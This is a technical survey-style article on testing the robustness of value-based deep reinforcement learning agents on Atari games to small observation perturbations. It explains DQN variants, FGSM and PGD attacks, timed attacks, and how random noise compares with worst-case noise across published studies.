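# Testing the robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents to observation noise on Atari games

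## Atari games, value-based agents and perturbed frames

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Cameras and sensors are never perfectly accurate, so researchers test how well an agent performs when its input contains small errors. In Atari tests, the game runs normally, but the experimenter slightly alters each frame before it reaches the network. The experimenter averages the agent's score over many episodes (playthroughs), once with unaltered frames (the clean score) and once with altered frames (the score under attack).

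Much of this work concerns value-based agents, which estimate the future reward of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. Since about 2020, it has relied heavily on four games (Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner) and on changes of one to a few grey levels per pixel, which a person would hardly notice.

### From the console to the network

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built a software layer on top of an Atari 2600 emulator that turns any supported game into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent receives a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours, and chooses one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The reward is normally the change in the game's score since the last frame. The console drew 60 frames a second, but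 the emulator can run at up to 6,000, which makes it practical to train agents on millions of frames. Bellemare and colleagues also saw an advantage in using games designed by other people, because researchers who design their own tests tend to favour their own methods.

Agents rarely get the raw screen. The usual preprocessing comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the first deep Q-network (DQN) on seven of the games. They converted each frame to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They used a square only because of their graphics code. Each frame becomes 7,056 numbers, which in the robustness work range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

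Two more steps concern time. With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action about every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between, giving 15 decisions per second of play. With frame stacking, the network receives the last four frames together, which lets the agent detect which way things are moving, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Stacking is optional, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, left it out of the agents used for comparison in most later work. Their networks receive a single frame, which in Pong does not show where the ball is heading, yet their undefended Pong agent still won every point.

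Rewards are also clipped during training, but published scores use the original values. Game scores differ greatly in scale, so Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, which let them use one learning rate for all games. Clipping changes nothing in Pong and Freeway, where points already come one at a time. With clipped rewards in BankHeist and RoadRunner, the agent learns to score often but has no reason to prefer a large reward to a small one.

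The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so an agent can get a high score by memorising a good sequence of button presses, as Machado and colleagues point out. Altering the frames would not affect such an agent, because it does not use them. Experimenters have two common remedies. One is to begin each episode with a random number of idle moves; *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) uses up to 30 in its evaluations. The other, which Machado and colleagues recommend, is "sticky actions", where the emulator occasionally repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

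### Q-values and the highest-value rule

The Q-value of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a point scored a hundred decisions ahead is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

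Nobody can compute this for every possible Atari screen, so a DQN approximates it with a network, and it learns from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation that follows. For each recorded step of play, in which action $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the network's estimate $Q(s,a;\theta)$ towards the target

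$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-).$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to a second copy of the network, which stays frozen for a while (2,000 steps in Zhang and colleagues' set-up) so that the target does not shift with every update. Training samples recorded steps at random from a large memory, since consecutive frames are too alike to be good training material. The network is small by current standards, with three convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, followed by fully connected layers. It has one output per action, so a single pass yields all the Q-values. Each game needs its own network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a DQN trained on one game could not play another well.

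Double DQN corrects a bias in the target. Estimates contain errors, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be one that erred upwards. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, work out a simple case: if all actions are really equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, where $m$ is the number of actions. That is half a point with three actions and about 0.9 with 18. Their remedy is to let the current network pick the action and the frozen copy put a value on it:

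$$y = r+\gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

This only partly solves the problem, because the frozen copy is an older version of the same network and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two separate value functions and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games. Zhang and colleagues used Double DQN agents.

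Dueling DQN changes the shape of the network. Wang and colleagues observed that in many situations the choice of action hardly matters, for instance on an empty road in a driving game, while it always matters how good the situation is. So they split the last layers into two streams. One estimates the value of the situation, $V(s)$, and the other the advantage of each action, $A(s,a)$. The network then adds them up, after subtracting the average advantage over all the actions in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

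$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\Big(A(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}A(s,a')\Big)$$

Without the subtraction, the split between $V$ and $A$ would be arbitrary, since one could add any constant to $V$ and take it off $A$. In the robustness papers, "standard DQN" means an agent trained without any defence. This agent is usually a Double DQN with dueling streams, because the papers commonly combine both modifications.

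A value-based agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, however small its lead. Wang and colleagues measured that lead in Seaquest, a submarine game, with a trained Double DQN. The best action beat the second best by about 0.04 on average, while the state values were about 15. An error that shifts all the action values equally is harmless, however large, but an error of a few hundredths that raises one action's value and lowers another's can make the agent choose a different action. Zhang and colleagues express this as a distance between the agent's behaviour on the true frame and on the altered one, which is either 0 or 1 when the agent always takes the highest-value action.

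Wang and colleagues argued that a separate advantage stream protects against noise in the training updates. It does not protect against altered frames, since the undefended agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked successfully also had separate streams.

Small gaps between action values explain why noise easily changes the agent's action, but they don't by themselves explain a collapse in score, since swapping two actions of nearly equal value should barely affect it. Noise strong enough to close a gap of 0.04 may also close much larger ones. The noise also returns at every frame, so small delays can add up. In Freeway, the chicken loses only a fifteenth of a second if it hesitates for one decision, but it never crosses the road if it hesitates at every decision.

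### The four games

In Pong the agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past a computer opponent. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

In Freeway, the agent moves a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Each crossing earns a point, a collision knocks the chicken back, and the game ends after a little over two minutes. The agent never loses points, so the lowest possible score is 0, and the time limit keeps the highest scores in the low thirties.

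In BankHeist, the agent drives a getaway car through a maze of streets and robs banks for points. Police cars appear after each robbery, and the agent tries to avoid them or destroy them with dynamite, which also earns points. The agent also has to manage its fuel, and leaving town opens a new maze.

In RoadRunner, the agent plays the cartoon bird, chased along a desert road by the coyote. The agent collects birdseed for points and has to dodge trucks and other hazards. Neither BankHeist nor RoadRunner has a score limit that matters in practice, because a good player survives longer and keeps scoring.

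Wang and colleagues list scores for random play, a human player and two kinds of agent:

| Game | Actions | Random play | Human | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3 | −20.7 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| Freeway | 3 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| BankHeist | 18 | 14.2 | 753.1 | 455.0 | 1,030.6 |
| RoadRunner | 18 | 11.5 | 7,845.0 | 39,544.0 | 44,127.0 |

The standard DQNs in the robustness literature score close to or above the values in the last column. Zhang and colleagues' agents averaged 21.0 in Pong, 34.0 in Freeway and 1,308 in BankHeist. In RoadRunner, a clean score of about 44,000 is typical. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents for six million steps per game, whereas van Hasselt and colleagues used 200 million frames.

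Random play does very poorly in all four games, so a trained agent's score can drop a lot. In Freeway, random play scores exactly zero, which makes the game hard to learn because an agent that never gets across receives no reward to learn from. One of Wang and colleagues' dueling agents finished training with a Freeway score of 0.0, without any attack.

### Observation noise and the budget

Observation noise here means any change to the frame the agent receives that leaves the true state of the game unchanged. Zhang and colleagues formalise it by adding an adversary to the usual description of a game, in the form of a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with $\nu(s)$ in the agent's observation. The agent chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the game continues from $s$. If the altered frame shows the ball slightly too high, the ball itself has not moved, and the error can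 affect the game only through the agent's action. Changes to the game itself, such as a faster ball, and interference with the agent's actions are separate problems, each with its own literature.

Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since an adversary could black out the screen. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, on the change to any single pixel. (Papers on DQN use the same letter for the share of random moves in training. The two have nothing to do with each other.) The permitted frames form the set

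$$B(s)=\{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, the ℓ∞ norm, stands for the largest change among all the pixels. It puts no limit on how many pixels change, and in practice nearly all of them may.

Zhang and colleagues set the budget for their Atari agents at 1/255. Greyscale images normally store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is one grey level, the smallest step such an image can represent. A pixel at 120 may become 119 or 121. The frame looks the same to the eye, but if all 7,056 pixels change by 1/255, the total change equals that of repainting about 28 pixels from black to white. Even with whole grey levels only, each pixel has three options, so there are $3^{7056}$ possible frames, a number with more than 3,300 digits and too many to search exhaustively.

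How a perturbed frame is chosen matters as much as the budget. Random noise shifts each pixel by chance, as a poor sensor might. Worst-case noise, also called an adversarial perturbation, is computed to do harm. At an equal budget it does far more harm than random noise, because its thousands of tiny shifts all push the Q-values the same way, while random shifts largely cancel out.

That computation is easiest for a white-box attacker, who has the network and its weights and can work out how each pixel affects each Q-value. One option for a black-box attacker, who lacks this access, is to train a separate network on the same game, compute harmful frames for it, and rely on their tendency to fool other networks too. Zhang and colleagues want to find the worst that measurement error could do within a given budget, so a stronger attacker is better for their purpose, even though a faulty camera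 doesn't use gradients to produce its errors.

### Two ways to compute a harmful frame

The standard white-box attacks come from image classification. There, an attacker alters a picture until the network gives it the wrong label. To carry this over to a DQN, one treats the action the agent would take on the true frame, $a^*$, as the correct label and the Q-values as the scores of the competing labels. A common measure of how far the network is from choosing $a^*$ is the cross-entropy loss:

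$$L(\hat{s},a^*)=-\log\frac{e^{Q(\hat{s},a^*)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(\hat{s},b)}}$$

It grows as the other actions catch up.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does everything in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which amounts to asking of each pixel whether brightening it would help or hurt, and then shifts every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

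$$\hat{s}=s+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s,a^*)\big)$$

A rough calculation shows why changing every pixel by a single grey level can be enough to change the agent's action. Suppose the gap between the top two actions is 0.04, the Seaquest average, and the network responds to small changes in proportion. If each pixel changes in the direction that narrows the gap, the step closes it once the average pixel has a slope of $0.04\times255/7056\approx0.0014$. At that slope, changing one typical pixel from black to white would narrow the gap by only about a twenty-eighth. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the slopes below this value.

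The weakness of FGSM is the assumption of proportionality. The slopes hold at the true frame and may be different a short distance away, so one full-sized step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$s^{k+1}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big(s^k+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k} L(s^k,a^*)\big)\Big),\qquad s^0=s$$

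The projection $\Pi_{B(s)}$ puts any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its true value back at the edge of the permitted range, and implementations also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Some versions start from a random point in $B(s)$ instead of from $s$. The loss can vary too. Zhang and colleagues give a more direct target, the lead of the best rival action over $a^*$,

$$\max_{a\neq a^*}Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*),$$

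which turns positive at the moment the agent changes its mind.

For their main Atari test, Zhang and colleagues perturbed the frames with ten steps of untargeted PGD, which counts any action other than $a^*$ as a success. A low score under this attack is solid evidence of weakness, since the attack found frames on which the agent fails, but a high score is weaker evidence of strength. The gradient search may have missed harmful frames, and this form of PGD tries only to change the current action, without regard to which change would ruin the game ten seconds later.

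## The first attacks on Atari agents, 2017

Researchers had known since 2013 that a tiny, carefully computed change to a picture can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Between January and May 2017, four groups reported that game-playing agents have the same weakness. Agents might not have shared it, because they gather their own training data as they play, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, pointed out that two agents trained on the same game could therefore rely on quite different features of the screen. Some training algorithms might produce agents that resist attack, and a perturbation computed for one agent might not affect another.

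### Perturbing every frame

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in four games: Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. They trained agents for each game with DQN and two policy-gradient algorithms, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). Policy-gradient algorithms train a network to output a probability for each action. A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel, and TRPO limits how much each update can change the policy. All the agents shared one network design and took the last four frames as input, each at 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers trained five agents per game and algorithm, kept up to three of the best, and averaged scores over ten episodes.

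The attack applied FGSM, a one-step gradient method, to every frame. A budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of a grey level, so saving the perturbed frame as an ordinary 8-bit image rounds it back to the original. An attacker who could only edit stored images could not deliver this perturbation. It is still striking that the networks failed on changes smaller than the smallest step in their normal input.

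Besides the ℓ∞ limit on each pixel, Huang and colleagues tried two others. The ℓ2 norm limits the root of the summed squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm limits the plain sum of the changes. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss and $d$ for the number of input values, here $4\times84\times84=28{,}224$. The ℓ2 attack adds

$$ \eta_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The ℓ1 attack can change the pixels by a total of $\varepsilon d$. It changes the pixels with the steepest gradients, each by as much as the pixel's range allows. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the total is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the best perturbation within this limit was a fake ball below the real one.

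At equal $\varepsilon$, the ℓ1 attack lowered scores the most, partly because of how the budgets are matched. If none of the $d$ input values changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the changes add up to at most $\varepsilon d$, so the ℓ1 budget allows every change the ℓ∞ budget allows and many more. This extra freedom also changes the test, since a person looking at the frame could see the second ball too.

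All three kinds of agent lost points, but the DQN agents lost the most, especially under ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

### Attacking without the weights

The earliest of the four papers already assumed an attacker who doesn't know the network's weights or architecture. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN while it was still learning Pong. Their attacker can change pixels but not the score, and knows what kind of input the DQN takes, how the game rewards it and roughly how often it refreshes its frozen copy.

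The attacker first trains a separate DQN on the reversed reward to get a policy that is good at losing. The attacker also sets up a replica of the target, with random starting weights, and trains it on the target's experience as the game goes on. At each step, the attacker looks up the losing policy's action for the next frame and computes a perturbation that gives that action the highest value in the replica. The target then receives the perturbed frame. If the perturbation also works on the target, the target is trained as if the losing action were the best one.

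The scheme depends on perturbations transferring between networks, so Behzadan and Munir tested this first. They took 100 recorded observations and tried to make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few influential pixels, succeeded every time. FGSM succeeded slightly less often as training went on. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected a second network. In the full attack, the target's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the target kept losing for the rest of the run.

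The 70% figure comes from an easy case, since the second network had a similar design and was trained on the same recorded play. The target was also weak. Behzadan and Munir used their own Python version of Pong, and an unattacked agent needed about 16 hours of training to win 51% of the time against a modest opponent. Their main experiment also differs from a robustness test, which perturbs only the observations of an already trained agent.

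Huang and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on one trained agent also worked against another. The attacker computed them on an agent trained either with the same algorithm from different starting weights or with a different algorithm. The attack was weaker than one computed on the target network itself, and weakest when the algorithms differed. Even then, it lowered the score substantially in most games, particularly when larger perturbations were allowed. All the agents shared one network design, so the experiment could not test whether perturbations also transfer between designs.

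The ℓ1 perturbations transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, those computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much harm as those computed on the target itself. This is plausibly because a fake ball misleads any network that follows the ball, while a pattern of tiny pixel changes exploits one network's particular weights. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes later experiments beyond Atari, in strategy games, where attacks designed for DQN remained effective against two policy-gradient algorithms.

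Because perturbations can transfer between networks, an agent that withstands a direct gradient attack may still fail against perturbations computed on another network. This can happen through "gradient masking", which the same five researchers and Jack Clark described in an OpenAI blog post, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). A network with masked gradients gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow, but the inputs that make it fail still exist. DQN is a simple example. Its chosen action normally stays the same under an infinitesimal change to the frame, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues had to turn the Q-values into probabilities before FGSM would work.

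### Choosing the moment

Perturbing every frame is wasteful if most decisions hardly matter. In Pong, it makes little difference where the paddle goes while the ball is at the far end of the screen. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an attack around this observation. An episode of $L$ steps allows $2^L$ different schedules of attack, too many to search, so they used a rule of thumb: attack when the agent has a strong preference between its actions. For a DQN they convert the Q-values into probabilities and take the difference between the highest and the lowest:

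$$c(s)=\max_a p(s,a)-\min_a p(s,a),\qquad p(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

The attacker perturbs the frame only when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold. If three actions have values of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, $c(s)$ is below 0.01 and the attacker waits. If the values are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5, $c(s)$ is about 0.28, because one action is much worse than the other two.

The attacker then tries to cause that mistake. Huang and colleagues counted any change of action as a success, but Lin and colleagues searched for a perturbation that makes the agent take the action it had rated lowest. They used a slower optimisation method, which Carlini and Wagner had developed against image classifiers, and limited the perturbation to 0.007 per pixel, or just under two grey levels.

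They tested DQN and A3C agents on Pong, Seaquest, Chopper Command, Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. A minority of decisions account for most of the damage, which helps explain how noise can ruin a score even when it mostly swaps actions of nearly equal value. The share of frames on which an attack changes the action is therefore a poor guide to the score, since an agent that errs on one frame in twenty may lose every point or none, depending on which frames are affected.

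Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in every game except Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially weak. Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger players may be harder to fool, since A3C usually scores higher, but two algorithms are little evidence for that. The two papers also used different attacks and budgets, and Huang and colleagues trained their A3C and TRPO agents for 200 million steps each but their DQN agents for two days on different hardware. It is fair to conclude that DQN is no safer than the policy-gradient methods, and it may well be less safe, but the disagreement over Pong leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

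Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used a different rule to decide when to attack. They tested only A3C agents playing Pong. A3C learns a policy along with an estimate of how good the current situation is. They applied FGSM at a budget of 0.001 whenever this estimate exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode and was very effective, while perturbing every tenth frame regardless of the situation affected about 125 frames and had little effect.

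In another variant, they computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and added it to that frame and the next nine. This worked as well as computing one for every frame, even though the ball kept moving. The harmful perturbation apparently changes slowly from frame to frame, at least in Pong, so the attacker can skip nine tenths of the computation.

In the terms of the dueling network, Kos and Song's timing rule uses the value of the situation, while Lin and colleagues' rule uses the spread in the advantages of the actions. When the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, the value is high but nothing the agent does matters. Lin and colleagues' rule would skip that moment, so it seems better founded, though neither group tried the other's rule. Their rule also needs only a single pass through the network to make the timing decision, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement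 Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024).

Later attackers needed far fewer frames. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), an attacker that could observe only the agent's inputs and action probabilities completely defeated a DQN in Breakout by perturbing 1% of frames. The "critical point attack" in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) predicts the result of each possible intervention and carries out the most damaging one, which reduced the number of attacked steps to one or two. The paper also proposes an attacker that learns when to attack.

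Lin and colleagues also proposed a more ambitious attack, called the enchanting attack, which tries to steer the agent into a situation chosen in advance. A second network, trained to predict future frames, estimates where a sequence of actions would lead. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats. The attacker then perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the game's new state.

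For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. These rates may overstate the attack's effect, because Lin and colleagues generated the targets by playing random actions from the starting point and counted any final frame close enough to the target as a hit. Over a few steps, an agent might often end up close enough without the attack, and they don't report a success rate for agents that weren't attacked.

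### Four set-ups and few defences

The four papers agree that undefended agents are easy to fool, but their numbers do not combine into a common scale.

| Paper | Games | Agents | Input | Attack | Limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Pong (own version) | DQN | four 80×80 frames | FGSM, JSMA | no figure given |
| Huang and colleagues | Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders, Chopper Command | DQN, A3C, TRPO | four 84×84 frames | FGSM, three norms | 0.001 and others (ℓ∞) |
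| Lin and colleagues | Pong, Seaquest, Chopper Command, Ms. Pac-Man, Qbert | DQN, A3C | four 84×84 frames | Carlini–Wagner, timed | 0.007 |
| Kos and Song | Pong | A3C | 42×42 frames | FGSM, partly timed | 0.001 and 0.005 |

Even an equal budget allows different amounts of total change in these papers, because their inputs differ in size. Kos and Song use a frame of 1,764 pixels, while Huang and colleagues use an input with sixteen times as many values. At a budget of 0.001, the total change can equal 1.8 pixels turned from black to white in Kos and Song's attack and 28 in Huang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also published their scores as curves, without tables of figures that later researchers could try to beat.

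None of the groups tried to find the lowest score an agent could fall to. Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it takes little computation, and accepted that it would succeed less often than a slower attack. Zhang and colleagues later called these FGSM attacks weak. No one in 2017 calculated a minimum score that an agent was guaranteed to get under any perturbation within the budget.

Work on defences had barely begun. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on perturbed frames and found it more resistant to FGSM, even at perturbation sizes it had not trained on, but warned that slower attacks might still defeat it. Behzadan and Munir did not test such retraining on their agent, but expected it to fail because the retrained network would have new adversarial inputs. In December, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) took the existing idea of perturbing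 only some frames and applied it during training.

The four 2017 papers cover six games between them, and only Pong appears in every paper. Pong is also the only one of the six in the later four-game test, whose other games are Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. Work on attacks still uses the older games. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses all four of Huang and colleagues' games, plus Qbert and Breakout. An attack tested on that paper's six games and a defence tested on the later four have only Pong in common, which Zhang and colleagues describe as one of the simplest Atari games.

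## Random noise compared with worst-case noise, 2017–2021

The 2017 attacks used computed perturbations, but real sensor errors are random and usually do far less damage. Kos and Song compared the two on their Pong agent by adding either random noise or an FGSM perturbation to every frame. They found that FGSM made the agent fail at much lower noise levels and described it as "orders of magnitude more effective". The number of pixels in a frame can explain a difference that large.

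### Why random changes largely cancel

Take the gap between the two highest Q-values, $g(s)=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,b)$. The agent changes its action when noise pushes this gap below zero. Write $w_i$ for the slope of the gap at pixel $i$ and $\delta_i$ for the change to that pixel. If the network responds in proportion to small changes, the gap moves by

$$\Delta g\approx\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i\,\delta_i.$$

Suppose the frame has 7,056 pixels and the slope has size 0.02 at every one of them, upwards at some and downwards at others. Each pixel changes by one grey level, 1/255. An attacker who knows the slopes moves every pixel in the direction that narrows the gap, so all the contributions add up:

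$$7056\times\frac{0.02}{255}\approx0.55$$

Random noise picks each pixel's direction by a coin toss. About half the pixels then narrow the gap and half widen it, and only the surplus on one side counts. The typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so one standard deviation of the shift is

$$\sqrt{7056}\times\frac{0.02}{255}=84\times\frac{0.02}{255}\approx0.0066.$$

The worst-case shift is 84 times as large as the shift from random noise, a factor equal to the square root of the pixel count. If the random noise can take any value up to one grey level, instead of always the full step, it is weaker and the factor rises to about 145.

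The slope of 0.02 is invented, but comparing the shifts with the average gap of 0.04 in Seaquest gives a sense of scale. The worst-case shift would be nearly fourteen times that gap. Random noise would close the gap only with a shift of six standard deviations, which happens less than once in a billion frames, or once in over two years of continuous play. Random noise can still change the action on frames with a much smaller gap, but the change should do little harm there.

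Random sensor noise also does less harm than an attack because its errors are new at each frame. An agent that moves its paddle the wrong way on one frame can move it back on the next, whereas an attacker can make it move the wrong way every time.

The calculation relies on the same linear assumption as FGSM, which is more plausible for a change of one grey level than for a change of fifty. Random noise would need steps of 84 grey levels, a third of the full range, to shift the gap by 0.55 in a typical frame. With steps that large, the slopes may be quite different and many pixels will have reached black or white.

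Real slopes are also uneven. In general the factor is the sum of the absolute slopes divided by the root of their summed squares,

$$\frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\le\sqrt{d},$$

and it reaches $\sqrt{d}$ only when all the slopes have the same size. An FGSM perturbation for a Pong DQN in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) contains whole patches where the gradient is zero. If only a quarter of the pixels had any influence, all equally, the factor would fall from 84 to 42. For an agent that receives four stacked frames, it could be as high as 168.

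The worst-case half of the argument has a version that does not need the linear assumption. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, prove that the action cannot change while the perturbation is smaller than

$$\beta=\min_{a\ne a^*}\frac{Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)}{L_a},$$

where $L_a$ is the steepest slope of the gap anywhere near the true frame. For a limit on each pixel, $L_a$ is the largest sum of absolute slopes. In the example that sum is 141, so a gap of 0.04 is safe up to about 0.0003, or a fourteenth of a grey level. The difficulty is finding $L_a$. Yang and colleagues estimate it by sampling nearby inputs, which makes their robustness score an estimate and not a proof.

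The square-root argument also requires the noise at each pixel to be independent of the noise at neighbouring pixels. Sensor grain roughly meets this condition. Blur changes neighbouring pixels together, and a black-out erases the whole frame, so their errors may not cancel.

### Noise added to a trained agent

Experimenters add noise at test time or during training. In a test-time experiment, which is the usual robustness test, the agent learns from clean frames and noise appears only during evaluation, after its weights are fixed. In a training-time experiment, the agent learns from noisy frames, so the noise can distort the Q-values it learns.

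*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) contains the broadest test-time comparison. It released agents for 55 Atari games so that other researchers could study them without training their own. The agents came from seven algorithms: three value-based methods (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X), two policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), and two methods that search for good network weights by trying random variations (an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm). All seven used the same convolutional layers and took four stacked frames as input.

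Such and colleagues tested agents with noise on 13 games, none of which is among the four that later became standard. They added normally distributed noise of increasing strength to the agents' input and averaged the results over three training runs. Scores, measured on a scale where 0 is random play, fell as the noise grew. The policy-gradient and evolutionary agents lost a smaller share of their noise-free performance than the value-based agents did. Such and colleagues published these results only as curves.

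In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) corrupted Pong frames in four ways, mainly to study whether a DQN can detect input unlike any in its training data.

| Corruption | What it does | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | adds an independent random amount to each pixel | standard deviation 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | turns random pixels fully black or white | 3% to 27% of pixels |
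| Motion blur | smears the frame at a random angle | five strengths |
| Pixelation | shrinks the frame and enlarges it again | down to 60% to 25% of its width and height |

The trained agents failed on almost all the corrupted versions. These corruptions are far larger than a budget of 1/255, with Gaussian noise ranging from a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels to about 97. In the worked example, 20 grey levels of random noise would shift the gap by about 0.13, three times the Seaquest average. Random noise can make an agent fail, but only when it is plainly visible. The benchmark doesn't show how quickly the agents get worse as noise increases, because it reports detection results instead of game scores and tests no Gaussian noise between clean frames and 20 grey levels.

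Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested two methods for detecting corrupted frames. One, an ensemble, trained several copies of the network and treated disagreement among their Q-values as a sign of unfamiliar input. The other, DropConnect, switched off random weights in a single network and measured how much the Q-values varied. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked corrupted frames above normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the strongest Gaussian noise, both scored about 0.83. With moderate motion blur, the ensemble scored 0.91 and DropConnect 0.71.

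The ensemble's detection score rose with the strength of Gaussian and impulse noise, but it fell from 0.82 to 0.63 when heavier pixelation reduced frames to 30% of their original size instead of 40%. This is possibly because heavy pixelation produces a plain, smooth frame that lacks the ball but contains nothing unusual. An agent could then play badly with little sign of a problem in its Q-values.

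### Noise during training

In *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) exposed agents to noise throughout training and compared DQN with two distributional methods, C51 and QR-DQN. Distributional methods learn the probability of each possible total of future reward, whereas DQN learns only the average. All three are value-based, because the distributional agents still choose the action with the highest average. The random noise was Gaussian, and the worst-case noise came from three steps of PGD.

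The Atari games were Breakout and Qbert, with three training runs each. Sun and colleagues also used CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives only four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed). The table gives each algorithm's final score with noise as a percentage of its score without noise.

| Task | Noise | Size | DQN | QR-DQN | C51 |
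|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | random | 0.01 | 59.1 | 81.1 | 146.5 |
| Breakout | random | 0.05 | about 0 | 73.1 | 88.7 |
| Breakout | worst-case | 0.0005 | 29.8 | 107.1 | 61.0 |
| Breakout | worst-case | 0.001 | about 0 | 132.6 | 6.3 |
| Qbert | random | 0.05 | 10.8 | 34.5 | – |
| Qbert | worst-case | 0.005 | 6.3 | 32.9 | – |
| CartPole | random | 0.05 | 44.2 | 54.5 | 67.0 |
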